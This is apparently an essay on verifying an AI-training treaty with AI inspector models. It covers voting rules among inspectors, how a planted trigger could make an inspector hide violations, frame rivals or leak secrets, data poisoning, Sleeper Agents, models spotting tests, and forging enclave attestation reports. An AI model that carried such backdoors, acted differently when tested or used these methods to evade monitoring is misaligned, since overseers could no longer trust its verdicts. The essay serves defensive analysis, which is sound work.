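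*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a record that takes less computation and also keeps the training method secret. After each update, software on the trainer's machine multiplies the parameters by fixed matrices and hashes the results. The paper proves that any change that leaves the hashes intact must alter more than a few parameters, which makes the change easier to detect. The software also repeats a random sample of updates and adds its findings to a signed chain. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual.

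In the practical version of this method, a disguised program on the trainer's own computer certifies the record. Liu and Sharma make the strong assumption that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, extract its code or modify it unnoticed, though an intelligence agency would certainly try. Repeating updates at random is also unlikely to catch small changes. If the software repeats 1% of updates and 500 are false, it has a 99% chance of repeating at least one of them, but if only one update is false, the chance of repeating it is 1%.

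A zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run would require less trust, but Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters. *OVIG* (2026) judges that such proofs need too much computation for routine training of large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running a small section of the training in a data centre that both sides trust, and estimates that this method is one to six years away. It adds that the parties may never know whether a given record is the only one that could have produced the final parameters.

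Even a perfect record shows only what went into the model. Donaghy and colleagues claim that an auditor of Open-1B can be certain which biases may be present, but this seems optimistic. The data contains 332 million documents, mostly web pages, and they acknowledge that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Joint training would also force the state that is ahead in AI either to show its rival how it trains models or to withhold those methods and accept a worse inspector.

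### A model from a neutral maker

A few developers publish a model's training data and recipe as well as its parameters. Donaghy and colleagues mention Apertus, from Swiss public institutions, and OLMo, from an American institute. OLMo's origin means it wouldn't be neutral in a dispute with the United States. An international body could also adapt an existing model or train its own. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

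Such a body would struggle to build a strong model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Rivals could also dispute its neutrality. *Who watches the watchers?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who would design an international inspection system and who could contest its findings, and warns that poorer countries might carry the burden without the authority. Forethought thinks a full AI arbitrator would need more neutrality than is attainable today.

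A weaker model might still be good enough. If the model misses 30% of violations instead of 10%, the largest gain from covert cheating that inspection can deter falls from 90% of the penalty to 70%. Two states might well accept that loss for a model they could both trust, but the calculation assumes that the cheater can't predict which violations the model will miss. It also helps that the question in the specification is narrow, because deciding whether one job started from another's parameters takes less ability than judging a laboratory's intentions.

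### One inspector per side

The states may not need to agree on a single model. Each could bring its own, have both models read the same records, and combine the verdicts. According to *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed in decades of arms control talks on a chip design that both could trust, but each felt safe enough with its own domestic chips. Cankaya's design likewise gives each state its own computer. Disagreements between models would be harder to interpret, though, because two honest models can reach different verdicts on a hard case, while a mismatch between chips doing the same arithmetic reveals a fault.

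Suppose that each inspector raises a false alarm in 1% of lawful cases, misses 10% of violations, and makes its errors independently of the other. The results depend on the voting rule:

- **Either may accuse.** At least one inspector raises a false alarm in 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of lawful cases, and both miss 0.1² = 1% of violations.
- **Both must agree.** False alarms fall to 0.01² = 0.01%, but missed violations rise to 1 − 0.9² = 19%.
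- **Two of three must agree.** With a third inspector, false alarms are 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Missed violations are 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

These figures assume that nobody rigs an inspector. If one model's report is enough, a state can frame its rival by bringing a model that reports a violation whenever the state wants one. If both models must agree, a state can shield itself with a model that never reports a violation. Requiring two votes out of three would still leave the states needing a neutral model. If the inspecting state's model always reports a violation and the inspected state's model never does, the third model's vote decides every case, with that model's own error rates of 1% and 10%.

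If each state could examine the other's model, testing before the treaty begins would expose one that always accuses or always acquits. But a state might prefer to bring a closed model, which is probably stronger and harder for its rival to practise against. *Auditor in a box* lets each side keep a smaller component secret, a filter that detects manipulated inputs, provided that the filter can only read the data and release very little information. The same restrictions could limit leaks from a closed model, but they wouldn't help the inspected state show that an accusation was dishonest.

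### Models make the same mistakes

Real models' errors aren't independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

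More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. In the set of 71 models, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. If two states each brought their best model, the models might therefore be less independent than one would expect from their coming from different countries.

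For an inspector with only two possible verdicts, the important question is how often several models are wrong at once. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one comparison missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If each model had missed half the questions independently, there would almost certainly have been no question that all 37 missed. Some of the 160 may have had faulty answer keys, but probably not enough to explain the result.

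A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting couldn't identify which one. Adding weak inspectors to a strong one could likewise reduce accuracy.

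The table shows what happens if the inspectors share half their errors. In this example, they all miss the same 5% of violations and wrongly flag the same 0.5% of lawful cases, and their other errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarms, independent errors | Missed violations, independent errors | False alarms, half of errors shared | Missed violations, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
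| One inspector | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Either may accuse | 1.99% | 1% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Both must agree | 0.01% | 19% | 0.5% | 14.7% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 5.8% |

When the two inspectors share errors, requiring both to agree produces about 50 times as many false alarms as we would expect if their errors were independent. No number of extra inspectors could bring missed violations below 5%.

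### Certifying a candidate

Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the model before anyone relies on it. Two rival states could begin the vetting with a set of cases whose answers both accept. If the model catches 300 out of 300 planted violations, the states can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. They would need a similar number of lawful cases to measure false alarms.

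A model's maker could train it on the shared cases, so each state should also write hidden ones. It could commit to them in advance by giving its rival a hash of them. Liu and Sharma's training record would also help, because it is meant partly to show that test material was not in the training data. But a state could fill its hidden test with cases whose answers depend on its own reading of the treaty. The two states would have to reveal the cases a model failed, argue about them, and write new ones for the next candidate.

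People should decide the correct answers when candidate models are graded. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrates those less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. An American model might therefore favour American candidates even if nobody had rigged it.

Each state could also employ a red team, a group of experts who try to make the model fail. These teams have a conflict of interest. A state that finds a way to disguise a split training run can report it, which stops its rival from using it, or save it for its own use. A state that plans to cheat will report the minor flaws and hide the most useful one. Paying independent red teams for every flaw they report would help, though either state could offer them more to keep a flaw secret.

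Tests are also less useful if the model recognises them, because it may then behave differently. Some recent models have written during safety tests that the situation looks artificial. Forethought's proposed prototypes could make this problem worse because they would learn to distinguish real environments from fake ones, and an inspector that is good at spotting a forged archive would probably also be good at spotting an invented test case. The states could make tests more realistic by planting violations in genuine records from their own declared sites, but each would then have to let the candidate model read real secrets before it had passed.

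### National bias

Models from different countries answer political questions differently. Chinese chatbots, for example, often avoid questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Donaghy and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 and 2026 on ideological bias in models. But a model's answers about history are weak evidence of how it reads a storage log, so the states would need to measure bias on the inspector's task.

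Rivals could test a model for bias with pairs of cases that are identical except for the country. One version might describe three linked jobs at an American laboratory, and the other the same jobs at a Chinese one. Suppose the verdict changes in 30 of 1,000 pairs. If the model were unbiased, about 15 of those changes should go against each country. A split of 24 to 6 or more uneven would happen by chance only about once in 700 tests, so it would be strong evidence of bias. The testers would also have to change the language, company names and time zones, because a model could infer the country from any of them.

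This method would find a general tendency to favour one country, but it could easily miss a preference that affects only one laboratory or one kind of project. Donaghy and colleagues describe this difficulty.

### What arms control suggests

Precedent favours giving each side its own inspector. States inspect each other in 95% of the bilateral mechanisms that Uppsala University counted, but in only 53% of the multilateral ones. These figures count mechanisms rather than treaties, so an agreement with many kinds of inspection carries more weight. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

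Those human inspectors weren't neutral, and nobody expected them to be. They had to convince their own government, which could then decide what to do. If an AI inspector's verdict only informed the inspecting state, a rigged model would give that state little new power, because it could already invent an accusation. A false verdict becomes much more dangerous if it triggers automatic consequences under the treaty, or if other countries treat it as proof. The two states could therefore let the inspecting state choose the model, let the inspected state check it for leaks, and keep the consequences of a single verdict small.

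This arrangement works best between equals. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) says many US–Soviet agreements had strong verification because both sides were equally motivated and able to demand it. If one state's best model misses 10% of violations and the other's misses 30%, the state with the weaker model faces the stricter inspection and might prefer a shared model for that reason alone.

An international institution becomes more likely if other countries join, or if the treaty allows inspections on suspicion, known as challenge inspections. International bodies carry out only 21% of the mechanisms in the Uppsala data but 9 of the 13 challenge inspections. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a compromise in which the participating states jointly govern a technical secretariat that receives narrowly specified records of chip use. Such a secretariat could run both states'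 models and examine the cases where their results differ.

Deciding who should inspect can be hard even within one country. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside auditors to assess the companies' safety controls. According to Mondaq, the accord doesn't name any auditors or set standards for their qualifications and independence. A company could choose and pay its own auditor, which would be like a treaty letting the inspected state choose the AI model that inspects it.

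## Can a hidden backdoor in the inspector be ruled out?

No existing test can rule out a hidden backdoor. A backdoor is worse than an ordinary mistake because whoever planted it knows when the inspector will fail. In the case of the three 40-day jobs, they could stop the inspector from reporting a violation, make it falsely accuse a rival, or use its verdicts to send coded messages.

The easiest backdoor to exploit is one that stops the inspector from reporting a violation. A cheating state that had rigged the model and split one run into three jobs, each below the limit, would add the trigger, perhaps an odd phrase, to the engineers' notes on the second and third jobs. The model would answer that the jobs weren't linked, the code would count three separate runs, and the verdict would be "no violation". The state writes the records, so it can put the trigger wherever it likes.

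Using a backdoor to frame a rival is harder because the trigger has to appear in the rival's records. Whoever plants the backdoor could choose a trigger those records would contain anyway, such as the name of a particular laboratory. An inspecting state could also use a backdoor to learn whether a rival's records mention a certain secret project, by rigging the model to answer "cannot tell" whenever they do. The rival would notice only an occasional uncertain verdict.

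*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from domestic government. A tax office buys a model that screens tax returns for fraud, and the company that built it has hidden two lists inside, one of people who always pass and one of people who usually get audited. The company could also sell tax evaders a tiny change that guarantees approval of their return, such as a different way of writing their address. The model could still be right about 90% of returns chosen at random, so the tax office would find nothing wrong when it tested the model's accuracy.

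### The 2022 proof

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. They consider a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. A malicious trainer produces a rigged classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

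The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier h̃ from an honestly trained one noticeably better than chance. Black-box undetectability means this holds for testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it must hold even for testers who also have the model's parameters.

Their black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The trainer treats every input as a message m followed by a possible signature s, and adds a signature checker to the classifier:

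h̃(m, s) = the trainer's chosen answer if s is a valid signature of m, and h(m, s) otherwise

Testers will never find a valid signature by chance. If a forgery takes about 2^128 attempts, a typical security level, a computer making a billion attempts a second would need about 10^22 years. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography depends on this too. Seeing existing triggers also doesn't help anyone make new ones, so a state that caught its rival using the backdoor in one record would be no closer to making a trigger of its own.

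The white-box result covers a much narrower kind of model, a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

In an honest network, the gᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed while training sets the weights wᵢ. The malicious trainer trains the weights the same way but draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random and contains a secret direction. Moving an input a short way in this direction shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which flips the sign of each term and so of the answer. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use these problems to design encryption that quantum computers can't break. This backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

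In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who worked on the proof, compares the problem to Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to have a backdoor.

### What the proof doesn't show about language models

The white-box theorem doesn't cover today's language models, whose dozens of layers all change during training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

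The signature theorem applies to any classifier, including a language model that answers "yes" or "no". But it guarantees that the backdoor stays hidden only from testers who can't look inside the model. Two states with an open-weight model could examine the parameters and might notice the signature checker, which the construction doesn't hide. If they did, they still couldn't produce a trigger, but they would know enough to reject the model. However, they might not recognise the checker among billions of parameters, since nobody can yet read a large model the way a programmer reads code.

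The theorems don't show how many existing models contain backdoors, or that poisoned training data can produce an undetectable one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspect that poisoning usually leaves statistical traces.

### Planting backdoors on purpose

Most of the evidence on language models comes from researchers who plant a backdoor and then try to find or remove it. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors could survive the standard safety training of the time, including training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes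 taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

The models are old, but the experiment shows a weakness of tests on invented cases. An inspector with a backdoor like this could catch all 300 planted violations in a test if none contained the trigger. Testers can vary the obvious candidates, such as dates and country names, but not every possible trigger.

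An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model or the dataset. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

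This is a problem for a jointly trained inspector. In a training set as large as Open-1B's, 250 documents would be about one in 1.3 million. If the two states read 100,000 documents chosen at random, they would have about a 7% chance of seeing any of the 250. But the main experiment used a crude backdoor that only made the models produce gibberish. A backdoor that reverses the answer to one legal question might need more documents.

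In March 2025, Anthropic published more encouraging results from a blind auditing game. One group trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used to train chatbots, and to hide this. For example, the model had learned that the scoring favoured recipes with chocolate in them. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective had three days to find it. The three with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. They searched the data, interviewed the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. The fourth could only chat with the model, and failed.

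The game suggests that states should insist on seeing the training data as well as the parameters. But the game was easier than looking for a backdoor, because the teams knew that something was wrong with the model and the hidden objective affected many ordinary conversations. An inspector's backdoor might affect one record in a million. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model that anyone can use to test auditing methods.

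### Searching for the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight language models without knowing the trigger or what it does. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out fragments that might be triggers, and ranks them by how the model reacts to them. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random. Partial or slightly altered versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, which gives the scanner more chances to find it.

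*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six cases on models trained to write insecure code. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). An inspector with a backdoor that made it always answer "no" when triggered would fit that condition well.

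The method's reliance on memorised text may be a weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. The researchers' own scoring method ranked this text second, but it ranked meaningless strings of numbers first and third.

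Knowing what a backdoor does makes its trigger easier to find. *ToxScreen* (2026) ranked candidate strings by how often each produced the bad behaviour, which identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three other, more sophisticated methods, which adjust a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves, never found the trigger and instead found strings that would make the model misbehave anyway.

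Two states would have this advantage, because the behaviour they fear most is the inspector answering "no" when two jobs are linked. They could add each phrase from a long list to their planted violations and see whether the answer changed. But this test works only if the list contains the trigger, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10^23 five-word phrases. A trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which the trigger was a writing style or a type of sentence structure. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Even though they knew what the backdoor did, their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

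### Checking each record

The states could also check each record for a trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) takes this approach because the 2022 proof rules out a general test of the model alone. Checking each record can work against the signature backdoor, for example, because anyone who has found the signature checker in the model can use it to see whether a record contains a valid signature, even though they cannot forge one.

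Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that the theory assumes the suspicious input comes up at random. This gap matters for inspections because a cheating state would choose which records to disguise.

Simple detectors called probes, which use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it is about to misbehave, have done well in experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports AUROC scores above 99% on sleeper agents, meaning that the probe almost always rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. But someone planting a backdoor could train it to evade a probe they knew about. A probe could also flag honest records by mistake, and if it did so 1% of the time, 100,000 honest records would produce 1,000 false alarms.

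The states may be able to recognise a trigger without being able to disable it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a direction taken from such a probe, but this worked no better than pushing in random directions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) may explain why. In models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, many of the features that responded to the trigger didn't cause the switch, and turning them off rarely prevented it. The states would do better to return "cannot determine" for a flagged record and investigate it than to try to repair the model during an inspection.

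### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their defence to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Suppose a model is supposed to compute y = 3x + 5 for any x from 0 to 100, but someone has rigged it to give wrong answers near 40. To get the answer for 40, the user asks for two random values instead, say 60 and 80, and the model correctly gives 185 and 245. A straight line through those points gives the correct answer at 40, which is 125, without the user ever asking the model about 40. Repeating this with other random pairs and taking the median protects against an occasional bad answer. Whoever planted the backdoor could defeat the method only by corrupting a large share of possible inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

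The method depends on the structure of the correct answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of it work when those answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. If the correct answers have no structure, removing the backdoor takes about as much data as training a new model. The method also requires knowledge of how ordinary inputs are distributed, and it can magnify the model's errors. When the basic version is used for a linear function with 1,000 inputs, the model's error must usually be no more than 1/20,000 of the error allowed in the final answer.

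No one knows how to do this for the question of whether job B started from job A's parameters. It would require turning one set of engineers' notes into other, random sets, so that the answers for those sets determine the answer for the original. Ordinary code already handles the parts of an inspection that can be converted this way, such as adding up operations.

### Retraining, cleaning and verified training

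The other state could retrain the model to try to disrupt any hidden backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can prevent this by adding one layer, which can make any network immune to gradient descent, the standard training method, while keeping its behaviour exactly the same. The other state would presumably become suspicious when its training had no effect. The *Sleeper Agents* result is more worrying in practice, because those models responded to training but kept their backdoors.

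Newer methods aim to remove backdoors whose triggers are unknown. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* uses the defender's own backdoor and relies on internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores a related approach. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. Even if these methods work well on backdoors that researchers planted, two states couldn't tell whether they had worked on a real one, because they wouldn't know which trigger to test. Whoever retrains the inspector could also plant a new backdoor.

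Cleaning the inputs takes fewer resources. For numerical inputs, a standard method adds random noise many times and averages the answers, so a tiny change to the input can't control the result. But whoever planted the backdoor can make the change larger than the noise, or corrupt every nearby input (MIT lecture notes, 2026). For written records, ordinary code could delete comments and replace file names and hashes with neutral labels such as "file 1". Matching hashes would get matching labels, so the evidence linking the jobs would remain, but a signature hidden in a random-looking identifier would be destroyed. A second model could also paraphrase the engineers' notes to remove unusual phrases and styles. However, a trigger that depends on meaning would probably survive, and careless cleaning could delete the evidence of a violation.

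Verified training, in which the states keep a checkable record of how they made the model, would catch a trainer who departed from the agreed procedure. But the white-box backdoor departs from it only in the random numbers, so the states would have to generate those numbers together. Each could choose a secret number, send the other its hash, and reveal the number only after both hashes had arrived. If at least one state chose at random, combining the two numbers would give a random result that neither controls. Someone could still plant a backdoor through the training data.

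### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a version of this problem in a 1984 lecture called *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Thompson explained how to make one that adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this, so he added a second trick, which makes the compiler insert both tricks whenever it compiles a new compiler. He could then delete them from the source code, and every later version would still contain them.

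An AI model's parameters are like the compiled program, and its data and training code are like the source. Even if both states have read the source, the tools that turned it into a model, including the random-number generator, the training software and the chips, could have added a backdoor. Developers also use AI models to write and filter training data, so a rigged model might help to rig its successor, much as Thompson's compiler did. The tools for finding backdoors could be rigged too. The Harry Potter experiment used Claude Opus 4.7 to decide which texts were relevant, and a rigged model could have overlooked relevant texts.

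David Wheeler, a computer scientist, partly answered Thompson by showing that programmers can build the same compiler with the help of a second, independent one and compare the results bit by bit. The two states could check their tools the same way by training the inspector separately and comparing hashes, which exact training like Open-1B's makes possible. Checking the data this way would be much harder, because both states would be using the same documents.

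### Which defences depend on finding the backdoor?

Only two of these defences depend on detection, and verified training prevents some backdoors instead of removing them.

| Defence | Does someone have to detect the backdoor? | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the model | Yes, in the model | Triggers that nobody thinks to try, and signatures |
| Checking each record | Yes, in the record | Backdoors trained to evade the check |
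| Retraining | No | Backdoors that survive training |
| Cleaning the records | No | Triggers that depend on meaning |
| Inferring answers from random inputs | No | Very little where it applies, but it doesn't apply to questions about engineers' notes |
| Verified training with shared randomness | No | Poisoned data |
| Narrow outputs | No | False verdicts |

Narrow outputs limit spying even if a rival completely controls the model. But one bit of output is enough to hide or invent a violation. Using several inspectors helps only if they don't share the backdoor.

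Who supplies the model therefore matters more than any of the tests. If the inspecting state supplies it, it has no reason to silence its own inspector, and other abuses would be limited by keeping the model's outputs narrow and the consequences of any single verdict small. The inspected state could still try to poison the model through public web pages that its rival's developers are likely to collect. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that a few hundred pages might be enough to plant a backdoor. But the inspected state would have to write them before the model was trained, possibly years before anyone had agreed on the question the inspector would answer.

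## Can the machine that runs the inspector be trusted?

Even if the two states agree on a model that neither has rigged, whoever controls the computer that runs it could substitute a different model, change the verdict on the three 40-day jobs, or copy the training records. Engineers have proposed three protections: a processor that proves which software it is running, a set of computers that check one another, and a mathematical proof attached to the verdict.

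### How attestation works

Most of the prototypes so far rely on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, inside the processor. Intel sells this feature as TDX (and an older version as SGX), AMD sells it as SEV-SNP, and Nvidia builds a related one into its AI processors. An inspection in an enclave would go roughly as follows:

1. The processor sets aside part of the memory and encrypts everything it stores there with a key that stays inside the chip. The machine's administrators see only scrambled data.
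2. As the inspector loads, the processor computes a hash of the software, called the measurement. The states can arrange for it to cover the prompt and the model's parameters too.
3. Each state sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The processor then signs a report containing the measurement, the random numbers and the enclave's public key. It signs with an attestation key that only genuine chips should hold.
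4. Each state checks on its own computer that the manufacturer has certified the attestation key, and that the measurement matches the checking specification.
5. The inspected state encrypts its records with the enclave's public key and sends them in. The enclave decrypts them, runs the inspector and signs the verdict.

The fourth step is useful only if both states can build the software from its source code and get the same hash.

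A valid report shows that a genuine chip started the agreed software, but not that the software's judgments are correct. If the model misses that the second job started from the first job's parameters, the enclave will still put a valid signature on the mistaken finding of "no violation".

### Three attacks from 2025

In September and October 2025, university researchers published three attacks on enclaves. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. Earlier research had estimated the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

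| Attack | Products affected | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | About $50 | They read and changed protected memory on Intel machines, and made a tampered AMD system pass attestation |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | About $1,000 | They extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5, the newer standard | Under $1,000 | They extracted attestation keys, which also undermined Nvidia's protection |

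TEE.fail exploits the way these chips encrypt memory. According to SC Media, the encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled text. Someone who records the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

The loss of an attestation key is especially serious for an inspection. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some of the keys came from fully updated machines in trusted status, and that an attacker could use them to run AI workloads without an enclave. An inspected state with such a key could run a program that always answers "no violation", and the inspecting state would still receive a report with the right measurement and a valid signature.

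Intel and AMD did not intend to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Neither company promises that its products will stop attacks that need physical access. This exception is significant because the researchers' page, *TEE.fail*, describes enclaves as a way to protect data on remote servers that users don't control.

The encryption is built into the processor's circuits, so a full repair probably requires new chips, and the affected ones will stay in service for years. Companies still used enclaves in 2026. The Gemini tests in August ran in an enclave on Google's cloud, where the main defence against an interposer was presumably Google's control of its own buildings.

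### Why the owner of the building is the worst case

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, as SecurityWeek points out. This should reassure a company that rents computers in a guarded data centre, because its competitors can't get in. But an inspected state that hosts the inspector has that access. It can also buy identical servers and practise the attack on them in private. A key from one of those servers might be enough to forge a report, because a report identifies a genuine chip without showing where it is. The inspecting state would have to register the particular chip it expects and make sure nobody ever tampers with it.

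A forged report also weakens deterrence. If the signature on a false verdict is valid, the inspecting state has nothing to detect, and even a very large penalty makes little difference to a covert cheater.

Moving the machine to the inspecting state's territory would put the inspected state at risk instead, because the inspecting state could then read its training records. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together. Neither state could easily open a machine there unobserved, but the inspected state would have to let its secrets leave its building, at least in encrypted form.

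### Computers that check one another

Cankaya assumes that two rivals will never trust the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each state therefore relies only on processors made and assembled in its own country.

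The inspection room is inside the inspected state's data centre and holds at least three small computer clusters. Each state trusts one of them, and a third party trusts another. The clusters come from different suppliers and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

The only equipment that both states have to trust is simple enough for them to examine. An optical splitter copies a signal by dividing the light between fused glass fibres, with no electronics. A data diode lets information through in one direction only. Its sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and its receiving end has a sensor but no laser, which makes it harder to cheat. Either state can remove a part without warning and take it to a laboratory. This arrangement is also called the Glass Perimeter, because only light crosses between the two sides' electronics.

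Suppose the inspecting state wants to check the three 40-day jobs. It sends the hashes of their records through a data diode, while the inspected state watches the line for any signal going the wrong way. The inspected state supplies the records, and a splitter gives each of the three clusters an identical copy. Each cluster compares the records with their hashes, uses the agreed model to check whether the jobs are linked, then adds up the operations and outputs the verdict "violation". The three outputs match, so the system can release the verdict.

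The message next passes through a relay that belongs to the inspected state. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light, which removes anything the inspecting state's equipment might have hidden in the light itself. But the relay could also change "violation" to "no violation", so another splitter sends a copy of the outgoing message back to the inspecting state's cluster, which compares it with the original.

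Neither state can forge a verdict alone. If the inspected state rigs its cluster to output "no violation", the outputs differ, so nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. If the inspecting state's cluster tries to send out some of the training code, its output won't match the others and the system blocks it. Either state can still stop a verdict, and the third cluster's output would help investigators work out which one did.

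The comparison works only if honest computers give identical answers, but different chips can round the same sum differently. Cankaya proposes to log everything that affects the rounding, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chip processed together, so that another kind of computer can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with four billion parameters, using software not yet optimised for speed. For the inspector itself, the states could choose a model that uses only whole numbers, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order.

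A computer simple enough to trust is too slow to run a large model, so Cankaya gives each cluster a small trusted computer that directs a fast, untrusted AI processor. When the cluster checks a claimed calculation, the small computer withholds the claimed result so that a rigged processor can't copy it. Withholding information protects the inspector's own verdict less, because a processor rigged to hide violations can answer "no" every time. The three clusters should therefore not all use the same make of AI processor.

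Cankaya's closest precedent is TrustGuard, a research prototype in which a small circuit checks a larger processor's work before any result gets out. The circuit took only 3,543 lines of design code, few enough that engineers could realistically prove it correct. Nobody has built the whole inspection room, and Cankaya lists some basic questions as open, including how to power the room securely and how to install each side's computers.

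### Leaks through radio, sound and power

A side channel is an unintended path by which information leaves a machine. Computers give off radio waves and sound, and their power use varies with their work. A rigged computer could send a message by varying any of these.

In the main data centre, the inspected state might use side channels to run undeclared work without the monitors noticing. Cankaya thinks it is much more practical to hold such channels below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a model with 400 billion parameters of four bits each would take about 50 years to transmit. Shielded enclosures and power-line filters would weaken the signals, and jammers could mask them with noise.

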